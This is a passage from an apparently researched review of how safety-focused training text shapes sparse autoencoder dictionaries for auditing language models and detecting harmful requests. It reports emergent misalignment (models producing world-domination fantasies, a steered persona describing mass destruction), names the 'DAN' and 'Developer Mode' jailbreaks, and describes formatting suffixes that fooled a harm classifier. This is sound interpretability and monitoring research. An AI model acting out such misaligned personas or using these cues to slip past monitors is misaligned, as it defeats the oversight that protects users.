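The last route leaves the first dictionary unchanged and trains a second one on whatever the first fails to reconstruct. Koriagin and colleagues compute the first dictionary's error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, on text from the new domain. The second dictionary produces its own reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of that error by minimising

$$\|e - \hat{e}\|^2 + \lambda R,$$

where $R$ is a sparsity penalty on its latents. Adding the two outputs gives the full reconstruction, $x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The second decoder has no constant vector, so it adds nothing when none of its latents fires.

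The same step can be repeated. In the general form given by *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the $j$-th dictionary in a chain rebuilds

$$x^{(j)} = x - \sum_{k=1}^{j-1} \hat{x}^{(k)},$$

where $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ is the output of the $k$-th dictionary.

Koriagin and colleagues compared several methods on United Nations debates, with a billion training tokens for each. One method trained a second dictionary with 1,024 latents. Another added 1,024 new latents to the old dictionary and trained only those. A third, called stitching, fine-tuned a copy of the old dictionary, then moved the 1,024 latents that had changed most into the original.

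| Method | Variance explained, general text | L0, general text | Variance explained, UN debates | L0, UN debates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 71.9% | 50 | 69.5% | 56 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.5% | 81 | 85.0% | 50 |
| Stitching | 71.9% | 50 | 70.3% | 57 |
| New latents (random start) | 71.6% | 52 | 77.4% | 64 |
| Second dictionary | 71.9% | 50 | 77.4% | 61 |

The second dictionary matched the added latents on the debates with slightly fewer latents active, and performance on general text did not drop. Full fine-tuning captured the debates much better than either, but made performance much worse elsewhere.

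With a second dictionary, an auditor can keep using the old labels, and the new latents form a short list. But the second dictionary needs a lot of text. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, because its poorly formed latents interfered with the first dictionary. A suspect model's fine-tuning data may contain far fewer tokens than that, as it did in AuditBench.

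The new latents can also be misleading, because they may represent only the part of a concept that the first dictionary missed. Suppose a model represents requests for a fake doctor's note along the direction $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, and the first dictionary has a latent for medicine along $(1, 0)$. That latent accounts for the first component and leaves an error of $(0,\ 0.8)$. The second dictionary would then learn the direction $(0, 1)$, about 37 degrees from the one the model uses. An auditor who steered with the new latent alone would leave out the medical part of the concept.

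### Real, synthetic and retrieved text

Researchers need a source of safety text whichever route they choose. Anthropic generated its bioweapons data synthetically. Synthetic text is easy to produce in bulk, but it can contain patterns that real requests don't have.

Bricken and colleagues found a misleading pattern in synthetic data while training classifiers on a dictionary's latents. A latent for academic formatting, such as word limits and italic headers, fired on 10–15% of the examples in three synthetic datasets. Most of those examples were harmless, so the classifier learned to associate the formatting with harmless requests. When the team added formatting instructions to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier labeled almost all of them harmless. A classifier trained on the raw activations made the same mistake, but the latents made the cause easier to find.

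Real jailbreaks also follow templates. Li and colleagues merged 51 public sources of harmful requests, jailbreaks and safety conversations. Their fine-tuned dictionary had latents for "Developer Mode" replies and for "DAN", a persona that many jailbreaks ask the model to adopt. These latents are useful while attackers reuse the templates, but they may not fire on a new style of attack.

Another option is to search ordinary text for passages that resemble a few examples. Muhamed and colleagues started with 9,200 tokens of physics papers and retrieved 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a web collection. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when they tested the dictionary on physics text in a different format. Training repeatedly on the original examples improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the other format, which suggests that the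 dictionary had learned the layout of the examples along with the physics. But retrieval can only find text that is already in the collection, and harmful requests are rare in web text.

### Prompts, replies and harmless counterparts

Training on users' messages alone was enough to improve the reconstruction of the refusal direction in Qwen. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model already represents the evidence of harm by the end of the user's message, which would explain this result. Concepts such as deception may appear only as the model writes its reply, so a dictionary meant to find them should probably be trained on replies too.

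Google trained its original Gemma Scope dictionaries for chat models on ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without any replies. Smith and colleagues suspected that these dictionaries lacked concepts specific to chat, and found that training on the model's own replies improved the detection of harmful requests. Li and colleagues included replies wherever their sources had them, but those replies came from public datasets, so they might be answers that the model under study would never give.

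The safety text should also include harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. Otherwise, training does little to make the dictionary separate harm from its subject matter. Suppose that medicine and dishonesty always appear together in the training text, each with a strength of 1, and that their directions are at right angles. Two separate latents would incur a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent that points halfway between them can reconstruct both with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ and a penalty of only about $1.41\lambda$, so merging the concepts lowers the loss. If the text also includes honest requests for a doctor's note, the merged latent makes errors on them, which favors separate latents.

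A poor match between harmful and harmless examples also causes trouble later, when an auditor compares the two sets to find the latents that matter. Smith and colleagues compared harmful prompts from the benchmark HarmBench with harmless general instructions from Alpaca. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to fire on question marks. The team then noticed that the Alpaca set contained questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They standardised the formatting to remove such differences.

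### Duplicates, chat format and test prompts

Copies of the same prompt raise its frequency without adding anything new. Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates but did not measure the effect. Exact matching also misses jailbreaks that place different requests inside the same template. If a template has 200 tokens and each request has 20, about 91% of the tokens belong to the template, and the dictionary will lower its training loss more by representing the template than by representing the requests. Auditors can check for this problem by removing the template from some prompts and seeing whether the supposed safety latents still fire.

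Many language models are trained on conversations in chat format, where special tags mark each speaker's turn. Bricken and colleagues found that the use of these tags has to match across the language model's training data, the dictionary's training data and the data for any later classifier. Adding the tags to the classifier's data, to match the model's, improved the classifier's results. In a mixed corpus, if only the safety half is in chat format, some latents that seem to represent harm might instead represent chat. Including ordinary chat in the general half would help separate the two.

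Researchers should also keep the prompts they plan to use for testing out of the dictionary's training text. In Li and colleagues' corpus, 2.9% of the safety documents, or about 42,000, were prompts from their evaluation benchmarks. They note that they used the dictionary only to select training data for other models, which were not trained on this corpus. The overlap would be a bigger concern in a test of the dictionary itself, which might do better on prompts from its training text than on new ones. Smith and colleagues found no significant effect from adding their probes' training prompts to a dictionary's fine-tuning text, but they tested the dictionary on different prompts.

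### Dead latents and needless splitting

A dictionary can have good average scores even if many of its latents never fire. Muhamed and colleagues report that fine-tuning with the tilted loss could leave many latents inactive when L0 was very high or very low. Auditors need to count dead latents on both general and safety text, because a latent that never fires on harmful requests may still be useful on other text.

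Too much safety text can cause the opposite problem, where one concept takes up many latents. Oversampling raises the frequency of every concept in the safety data, including those that already have a latent. Very common concepts may then keep taking up more latents, as in the model by Michaud and colleagues. A corpus full of one jailbreak might therefore produce a dozen latents for the jailbreak's opening words. An auditor would see a cluster of latents with similar directions and almost identical labels. If the cluster shrinks when the auditor retrains the dictionary with a smaller share of that jailbreak, the training mix was probably the cause.

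Splitting can also create blind spots through feature absorption, in which a broad latent stops firing on some cases because a narrower one fires on them instead. For example, a latent for requests to forge documents might fire on fake contracts and certificates but not on fake doctor's notes, which have their own latent. A monitor based on the broad latent would miss the notes, even though the latent's label seems to cover them. O'Neill and colleagues argue that training on a narrow domain reduces both splitting and absorption, but their main evidence concerns reconstruction and label quality. A more direct test is to run new examples of each kind of forgery through the dictionary and see which ones don't activate the broad latent.

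## Does safety data produce latents that were not there before?

The language model's weights stay fixed while a dictionary trains, so safety data can change which of the model's existing concepts get their own latents, but it cannot give the model new concepts. Researchers look for such changes by comparing the latents of a targeted dictionary with those of a general one. But two dictionaries can also differ for reasons unrelated to safety data.

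### Anthropic's oversampling note

Early evidence comes from a short note Anthropic published in September 2024 on oversampling bioweapons text, part of a search for latents to use in classifiers. Before the team added its synthetic text to the training mix, the most relevant latents covered how to make dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. Afterward, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts covered a much narrower topic within that subject, as did another important latent.

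The note gives no count of such latents before or after the change. It also doesn't describe a dictionary trained the same way but without the synthetic text, so it is hard to separate the text's effect from other differences between the two dictionaries. Anthropic asked readers to treat the result like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

Even so, another team's paper, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), cites the note to support adding task-specific data. The team gave conversations a larger share of its dictionary's training text because its safety tests were conversations, but wrote that the best mix "remains unclear".

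### A general dictionary adapted to safety text

Li and colleagues started from LlamaScope, a public general dictionary with 131,072 latents for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and continued its training on 327 million tokens from their 51 safety sources and an equal amount of general text. Explained variance rose from 73.0% to 84.3% on safety text kept out of training, but only from 75.6% to 76.0% on general text. Extra training alone probably does not explain the gain on safety text, since it would have helped more on general text too.

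The gain may still be weak evidence that the adapted dictionary learned harmful concepts. The test documents came from the same 51 sources as the training text, so they probably shared many of its jailbreak templates. In the extreme case where templates accounted for 42% of the variation in the safety activations and the adapted dictionary learned to rebuild them perfectly, explained variance would rise by the same 11 points with no improvement on anything else.

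Li and colleagues also counted safety latents before and after. They gave each latent $j$ a score that compares how often it fires on safety prompts and on general ones:

$$\text{Score}(j) = \log\frac{p_j^{\text{safe}}}{1-p_j^{\text{safe}}} - \log\frac{p_j^{\text{gen}}}{1-p_j^{\text{gen}}}.$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of prompts on which the latent fires at least once. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. Any latent with a score above zero counted as a safety latent. With safety prompts from the TRIDENT-Edge dataset, the count rose from 54,390 to 58,729. The second set included 11,776 latents whose index (position in the dictionary) was not in the first set. The total grew by only 4,339, so 7,437 latents from the first set must have dropped out.

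This definition of a safety latent is broad. A latent that fires on 3% of safety prompts and 2% of general ones qualifies, with a score of about 0.4. The second set contains 45% of the dictionary. Li and colleagues had a language model judge the original latents by their labels. It classified only 7,509 of the 54,390 as being about safety, and one of the 50 highest-scoring latents was about pedicures.

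According to Li and colleagues, most of the 11,776 new latents describe harmful topics. Their examples include latents for money laundering, stalking, Ponzi schemes and jailbreak templates. But they wrote the new labels from passages in the training mix, half of which was safety text, so a latent with a broader meaning could easily get a label about harm. One example in the jailbreak group is just a latent for the word "bypass". Another new latent fires on the word "self-harm", although the original dictionary already had one labeled as references to self-harm and suicide.

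### Emergent misalignment and a small share of bad data

Arditi's team tested different training mixes more directly in a study of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated areas too. Betley and colleagues, who coined the term in 2025, found that models trained only to write insecure code sometimes produced fantasies of world domination or named Hitler as an ideal dinner guest.

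*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) trained dictionaries on two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Each dictionary had 131,072 latents and was trained on 500 million tokens. About 70% of the tokens were pretraining text from the Pile, about 30% were chat from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and about 0.5% were misalignment data (insecure code and bad medical advice).

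The team then fine-tuned each chat model on bad medical advice, which made it misaligned in general. They ran medical questions through the model before and after this fine-tuning and averaged the activations at the last token before the reply. The difference between the two averages, $\delta$, shows how fine-tuning shifted the model. For each latent direction $d_i$, they computed the cosine similarity

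$$s_i = \frac{\delta \cdot d_i}{\|\delta\|\,\|d_i\|}$$

and kept the 200 latents with the highest values. This approach resembles the one OpenAI used to find persona latents in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

To narrow the list to ten latents for each model, the team read the latents' labels and steered with each latent while the model answered 32 two-choice questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet. One latent in Llama fired on jailbreak prompts that asked the model to play an evil character, and steering with it made the model describe plans for mass destruction. Another fired on text about psychological manipulation. Removing the ten latents from a single layer considerably reduced the share of misaligned answers, though some remained.

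Since the dictionaries were trained on the original models, before the bad fine-tuning, those models must already have represented something like these concepts. To see which training text had produced the latents, the team trained three more dictionaries on one layer of Llama. The first used the same pretraining and chat text without the misalignment data, the second only chat, and the third only pretraining text. The pretraining-only dictionary yielded substantially fewer latents relevant to misalignment. The two dictionaries trained on chat data did well even without the misalignment data.

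The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the 0.5% had an effect beyond that of the chat data. The team was not very confident in the result and wanted more checks. They trained only one dictionary for each mix.

The 0.5% amounted to about 2.5 million tokens, which may have been enough to matter. If the cut-off from Claude 3 Sonnet applied here, a concept would need to occur about 3,800 times in training, or once in every 650 tokens of the misalignment data, to have an even chance of getting its own latent. A concept such as careless medical advice could plausibly occur that often. A more likely explanation is that the chat data already contained enough villains and jailbreaks to produce the persona latents. The steering questions tested for general misalignment, so they could also have missed a latent for one particular kind of bad advice.

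### The control with good medical advice

As a control in the same study, the team also fine-tuned the models on good medical advice. To their surprise, many of the "misaligned" latents became stronger there too, which makes these latents harder to interpret. The increase tended to be larger with bad advice.

The team suggested, with "extremely low confidence", that the original chat models strongly suppress these latents, so any fine-tuning brings them back a little. A researcher from the original work on emergent misalignment replied that narrow fine-tuning may make a model worse in general, including at knowing how an assistant should behave. In that work, models trained on safe code also gave misaligned answers, though at a very low rate.

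The control shows that harmless data can also strengthen an "evil persona" latent, so an auditor who saw only the model trained on bad advice could not treat a stronger latent as proof of harmful training data. The size of the difference is also hard to judge, because the team chose the ten latents from those that had shifted most in the misaligned model. Latents chosen this way tend to show a larger shift in that model than random latents do, even if part of the shift is due to chance.

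To check how much chance affected the fine-tuning, the team repeated it with three random seeds, the numbers that set a training run's random choices. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 latents were the same in all three runs, including all ten chosen ones. In Qwen, 158 of the top 200 were the same. Five of Qwen's ten chosen latents appeared in all three runs, and nine appeared in at least two. But all the runs used the same dictionaries, so the check does not show whether retraining the dictionaries would produce the same latents.

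### Changed indexes and split latents

A latent can look new even if the dictionary already covered its concept. Li and colleagues count 11,776 new latents by index, but the number of new concepts could be higher or lower. Some of these latents may have moved to a new concept during training. Others may have kept their old meaning and started to fire on slightly more safety prompts, which was enough to lift their score above zero. A latent that switched from one harmful topic to another would not be counted, because its index was already in the safety set.

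Comparing directions is better than comparing indexes, but an auditor can still mistake a split latent for a new discovery. Suppose a general dictionary has one latent for fraud, and a targeted dictionary has three, for fake invoices, fake charities and fake landlords. The directions of all three may differ enough from the old one to look new. If the three latents fire only where the fraud latent already did, they add detail but don't cover anything new. That detail can still be useful. Anthropic's team wanted narrower latents, and its results are consistent with a split of its earlier broad latent.

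One way to test for a split is to check how well the old dictionary predicts when the new latent fires. If the old fraud latent fires on every fake invoice, the concept was merged into a broader one. If no single old latent matches but five together do, the concept was spread across several latents. The concept seems to have been missing only if even a large combination of old latents fails to match.

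For their finding about rare physics words, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent in their physics dictionaries most encouraged the model to output. They then calculated what share of the rare tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. A token counted only once even if several latents promoted it, so splitting one latent into several could not easily inflate the result. Their comparison dictionary also received further training, so extra training probably does not explain the difference. The main weakness is that the measure depends on single tokens, so it would work for a technical term but not for deception, which no single token identifies.

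### Differences between random seeds

A random seed determines a dictionary's initial weights. To measure how much the seed matters, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched latents across the two dictionaries and counted two latents as shared if their encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

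For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents each shared only 30% of them. A researcher who had added safety data to the second dictionary's training set might have attributed the other 70% to that data. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, two dictionaries with about 33,000 latents each shared 42%. Even across nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

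A latent can have a sensible label and still not reappear when the dictionary is trained with a different seed. One of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest latent in the other dictionary fired on fragments of words. In a safety comparison, the general dictionary could likewise lack a sensibly labeled latent because of its seed rather than its training data.

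The problem may be worse for rare concepts. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a latent had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They were also more likely to represent word fragments or punctuation, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less.

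Some of this instability arises because dictionaries divide up the same information differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different dictionaries covered much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions did not match. Suppose a model represents threats in a plane. One dictionary might divide the plane into threats of violence and threats to reputation, and another into open and veiled threats. Each would seem to contain two latents that the other lacks.

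Even so, the choice of text seems to matter more than the seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* describes 73 dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Between 55% and 83% of latents had a close match when only the seed changed, compared with 6% to 29% when the text changed. The lowest value came from comparing simple synthetic stories with web text, a much bigger change than adding a little safety data. According to the study, some latents specific to one dataset may also describe the dataset more than the model.

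The main studies rule out different explanations:

| Evidence | Could a changed index explain it? | Could a split explain it? | Could the seed explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, narrower latents | No, it compares topics | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, 11,776 newcomers | Yes | Yes | Unlikely, same starting weights |
| *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, four mixes | No, it compares steering effects | Yes | Yes |
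| Muhamed and colleagues, rare words | No, it compares words | Unlikely, each word counts once | Unlikely, same starting weights |

Muhamed and colleagues have the best controls, but their clearest results concern physics. The Qwen experiment on refusal also used a measure that latent splitting would not inflate, but it did not test different seeds. A stronger test would be to train, say, ten general and ten targeted dictionaries with different seeds, then look for latents that appear in almost all of the targeted dictionaries and almost none of the general ones.

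A dictionary can detect a concept that was absent from its training data. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), a dictionary for an image model was trained without any pictures of tench, a kind of fish. It could still detect tench reasonably well, though less accurately than when the pictures were included. A general dictionary may therefore already have a usable latent for a danger that its training text barely mentions.

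### Better reconstruction and better use

Average reconstruction is a poor guide to whether a dictionary will help an auditor with a task. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes Gemma Scope dictionaries that were trained further on LMSYS chat. Overall losses were similar before and after, but the cosine similarity between the true refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98, meaning the angle between them fell from about 31 degrees to 11.

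Li and colleagues found that reconstruction improved a great deal, but using the dictionary gave mixed results. They used safety latents to choose a small, varied set of prompts for safety training, once with the original dictionary and once with the adapted one, then trained two models on each set. Their overall score, F1, combines how often a model avoids unsafe replies with how often it answers harmless requests.

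| Model trained | Dictionary used | Unsafe replies to S-Eval jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless PHTest prompts | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5 9B | Original | 26.20% | 14.20% | 87.09 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Adapted | 18.49% | 14.93% | 87.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 12.54% | 27.73% | 82.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adapted | 10.66% | 38.32% | 79.39 |

The adapted dictionary led to fewer unsafe replies on this set of jailbreaks, but both models did worse on another set, Jailbreak-Distillation. The Llama model also refused many more harmless requests, which lowered its overall score. Li and colleagues concluded that a public general dictionary was "sufficient" for their purpose. The adapted dictionary's safety text included benchmark prompts, so the training prompts selected with it may have been better suited to those tests. Even with this possible advantage, it did not clearly improve the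 overall result.

*Mind the Tail* (2026) reports a similar result for image data. It used dictionaries to select a tenth of a dataset for training an image classifier. On one collection of bird photographs, the classifier reached 43.0% accuracy with a dictionary trained on the same collection and 42.9% with one trained on a large general image collection. On a second bird dataset, the general dictionary did better. A general dictionary may already be detailed enough for choosing varied examples.

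Targeted data helped more when the task depended on particular latents. Muhamed and colleagues studied a classifier meant to tell professors from nurses. It had been trained on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, so it relied partly on gender. When they removed the latents that carried gender information, accuracy for the group it classified least accurately was 12.5% higher with dictionaries fine-tuned on similar biographies than with general ones. They chose which latents to remove using labelled examples from a balanced dataset, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem would not have.

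A dictionary trained only on safety prompts can still have latents that are hard to interpret. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) trained one with 12,288 latents on 134,218 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. One latent fired on requests for conspiracy theories and fabricated stories, but also on requests to extract subject lines from company emails. A simple model built on 75 of the latents was 69.6% accurate at predicting whether Llama would refuse a prompt, compared with 68.0% for always guessing that it would comply. On a set of harmful prompts, half of which Llama refused, the model was 63.9% accurate. Habibi and colleagues warn that some latents may follow surface features such as imperative phrasing. They did not train a general dictionary for comparison, so their results do not show whether safety data made the latents better or worse.

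Targeted data may help partly by making latents easier to label. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that detect AI-written text from the latents of Gemma 2 2B. On one test set, fine-tuning the general dictionaries on text from the task raised the F1 score from 88.9 to 92.2. Keeping only latents whose labels accurately predicted their activity lowered the general dictionaries' score to 80.9 but left the fine-tuned dictionaries' score at 92.2. On another test set, the two kinds of dictionary did about equally well without this filter. The most useful latent in the fine-tuned dictionaries fired on stock phrases that AI models use to decline personal questions. The general dictionaries relied more on the subject of the text, with top latents for subjects such as HTML attributes and software licences.

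## Do targeted dictionaries detect harmful requests better?

Detection is a harder test of a dictionary than reconstruction, but it is easier to score because researchers can run the detector on labelled prompts and count its mistakes. The alternatives to a targeted dictionary are a general dictionary and a linear probe on the raw activations, which needs no dictionary. If the probe works as well, an auditor who only wants a detector has little reason to train a dictionary.

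### How latents become a detector

A dictionary gives every latent a strength on every token, but a detector needs one verdict for the whole prompt. A common solution is max-pooling, which keeps the highest strength that each latent reaches anywhere in the prompt:

$$z_i = \max_t f_i(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. A classifier then adds up the pooled strengths with learned weights,

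$$s = b + \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

and flags the prompt if $s$ is above a threshold. To keep the classifier sparse, researchers either limit it to $k$ latents or add an L1 penalty, proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$, which pushes most of the weights to zero.

Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note. A latent for medical paperwork reaches a strength of 3 on the word "note". A latent for forgery reaches 2 on the word "fake" but only 0.5 on the last token, where the medical latent is inactive. If the medical latent has a weight of 0.2, the forgery latent has a weight of 1.5, and $b = -2$, the pooled score is $0.6 + 3 - 2 = 1.6$. This is above the threshold of zero, so the detector flags the request. The score from the last token alone would be $0.75 - 2 = -1.25$, and the detector would miss the request. A genuine request for a doctor's note activates only the medical latent and scores $0.6 - 2 =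 -1.4$, so the detector does not flag it.

The usual linear probe computes $s = w \cdot x + b$ from the raw activation $x$ at a single token, often the last. Max-pooling suits raw activations less well because a single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum usually doesn't either.

Most of the studies below report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the threshold for flagging a prompt, so a detector with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes if its threshold is set badly.

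### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues built classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one human-written set. The dictionaries came from the middle layers of a small 18-layer model and of Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionary had a million latents.

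Oversampling synthetic biology text in the dictionary's training data improved detection on every test set except the human-written one. This is the study's most direct evidence that a targeted dictionary can detect harm better than a general one, but the exception weakens it. The dictionary's extra text, the classifier's training prompts and all the test sets that improved were synthetic, so some of the gain may have come from latents that matched the style of synthetic prompts.

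On the synthetic sets, max-pooled latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better. On the human-written set, raw activations from Sonnet did slightly better. Reading only the last token also worked better than max-pooling on that set. Bricken and colleagues are not sure why, but they note that pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active latents per prompt, and so more chances to fit quirks of the synthetic data.

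The latents had the largest advantage over raw activations on prompts in unfamiliar forms. One test set consisted of synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. With a dictionary trained on a mix that was 90% biology data, the latent-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. In one example, a biology student asked about recovery from pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier's label changed when the question was in texting shorthand, while the latent-based classifier correctly labelled both versions harmless.

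These scores compare latents with raw activations, so they do not show how much of the advantage came from the biology text. Bricken and colleagues called the work preliminary and still considered raw activations a strong baseline, preferable when accuracy matters more than understanding the classifier. To make classification easier to follow, they also built decision trees that check in a few steps which latents fired. The trees were less accurate than the weighted sums but more accurate than trees built on raw activations.

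### The academic-formatting latent

These classifiers incorrectly used instructions about academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless. To see how much they relied on this cue, Bricken and colleagues removed the formatting latent and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets but did not change on the human-written one.

The false cue had therefore inflated the scores of classifiers that relied on it, because several of the synthetic test sets shared that cue with the training data. Flaws in synthetic data can go unnoticed when the training and test prompts come from similar generators, and the only protection is a test set from a different source.

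The formatting instructions that caused errors in both kinds of classifier came from the passages that activated this latent most strongly. For comparison, the team wrote suffixes based on the coordinates with the largest weights in the raw-activation classifier. These suffixes were polite phrases of thanks and had little effect.

A dictionary may not be necessary for this kind of debugging. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) noticed that a latent for punctuation separated AI-written from human text well in one dataset. The AI passages more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. They then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

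### Google DeepMind's test with new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a test of whether detectors work on jailbreaks that were not in their training data. They expected latents to have an advantage because a classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than a probe that can use every dimension of the activations.

The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. A prompt counted as harmful if the user wanted harmful help, even if a jailbreak got the model to comply. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from HarmBench, some of which used one of four jailbreaks, with harmless requests from Alpaca. The team also created harmless prompts containing harmful text, which a detector that reacted only to alarming words would misclassify. For example, some asked the model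 only to count the words in a dangerous request.

The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples differed in kind from the training data and came from other sources. They included harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The team added two new jailbreaks and two new ways of making harmful text innocuous, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. They had put weaker jailbreaks in the training set to make this test harder.

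The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Detectors that used a single latent did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Detectors with about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the out-of-distribution set, the opposite of what the team had expected. Most of the gap closed with as few as five latents, but some of it generally remained even with up to 50.

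Part of the problem was information that the dictionary left out. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error, a probe's score splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot e.$$

A probe trained only on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ cannot use the second part. With the general Gemma Scope dictionary, this limitation lowered AUROC by less than 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on the out-of-distribution set, so an auditor who tested only on familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

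In related earlier work, Bricken and colleagues found that where latents did worse than raw activations, also giving the classifier a score computed from the error $e$ closed the gap. The error alone did about as well as the latents. They suggest that the sparsity penalty shrinks each latent's strength, which leaves a trace of every active latent in the error.

### Chat data helped, but extra harmful prompts did not

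Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed about half the gap between latent-based detectors and the linear probe. In some cases the best single latent came close to the probe, which suggests that fine-tuning gave the dictionary a cleaner latent for harmful intent. Fine-tuning recovered less of the information missing from the dictionary's reconstructions. On the out-of-distribution set, a probe on those reconstructions lost 0.048 of AUROC before fine-tuning and 0.039 after, a reduction of about a fifth. Chat data may therefore have helped mainly by gathering information about harm into fewer latents.

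The team got similar results whether they added the chat data by training from scratch, by fine-tuning, or by resetting some latents and then fine-tuning. The starting point for fine-tuning also made no systematic difference. They tried dictionaries for the base model and the chat model, as well as an earlier checkpoint, which kept total training equal to that of a dictionary trained from scratch.

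Smith and colleagues came closer to a targeted dictionary when they added the probe's own training prompts to the dictionary's training data, but they again saw no significant effect, however often they repeated the prompts. This is evidence against a large benefit from adding a few thousand harmful prompts to ordinary chat, but we can infer little from it about bigger datasets. Repeating prompts provides no new examples, and these prompts used only four jailbreaks. Random differences between dictionaries could also have hidden a modest gain, and the team suspected that a larger set of test prompts might have revealed differences. Li and colleagues had far more safety text but did not use their dictionary as a detector.

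### How both studies can be right

The Anthropic study looked for prompts about biological weapons, while Smith and colleagues looked for harmful intent. Evidence that a prompt concerns biological weapons can be scattered across many words, so it helps to pool latents over the whole prompt. In Gemma, information about harmful intent seems to collect at the token that ends the user's turn. Smith and colleagues found that using that token alone worked about as well as max-pooling, which removed the main advantage latents had in the Anthropic study.

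The classifiers and data differed too. Anthropic's classifiers could use any latent that the L1 penalty did not remove, while DeepMind's main tests allowed at most 50. DeepMind's researchers had also removed misleading patterns from their data, which they note helped the linear probe as well, while Anthropic's training prompts still contained the formatting cue. Finally, a change of language is a different challenge from a new jailbreak. On human-written prompts, raw activations did slightly better for Sonnet, which is close to DeepMind's result.

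Kantamneni and colleagues offer a less favourable explanation, which is that Anthropic's baseline was too weak. Bricken and colleagues tested raw activations at the last token and with max-pooling, but neither method lets a probe learn which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues built one that does, by giving each token a learned weight:

$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_u e^{q \cdot x_u}}.$$

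The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe reads from it. When every method used only the last token, latents beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooling the latents raised this share to 19.6%, but adding the new probe to the baselines lowered it to 8.7%. This weakens the case for latents over probes, but it isn't direct evidence about the value of biology data, because the dictionaries were general and most of the tasks were unrelated to safety.

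Anthropic's result on translated prompts also looks less typical in light of later work. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. The Anthropic study covers only one subject, and the other studies used different models and dictionaries, so it is unclear whether the biology text made Anthropic's latents less dependent on language.

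### Newer detectors built on latents

Dictionaries have done better in some later tests without any added safety data. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o. They used 136 billion tokens of pretraining text and then 7.7 billion tokens of chat, none of it chosen for the detection tasks. Max-pooled latents beat an ordinary last-token probe at detecting harassment, violence and false answers. With plenty of labelled examples, the classifier needed only ten latents to be competitive at detecting harassment.

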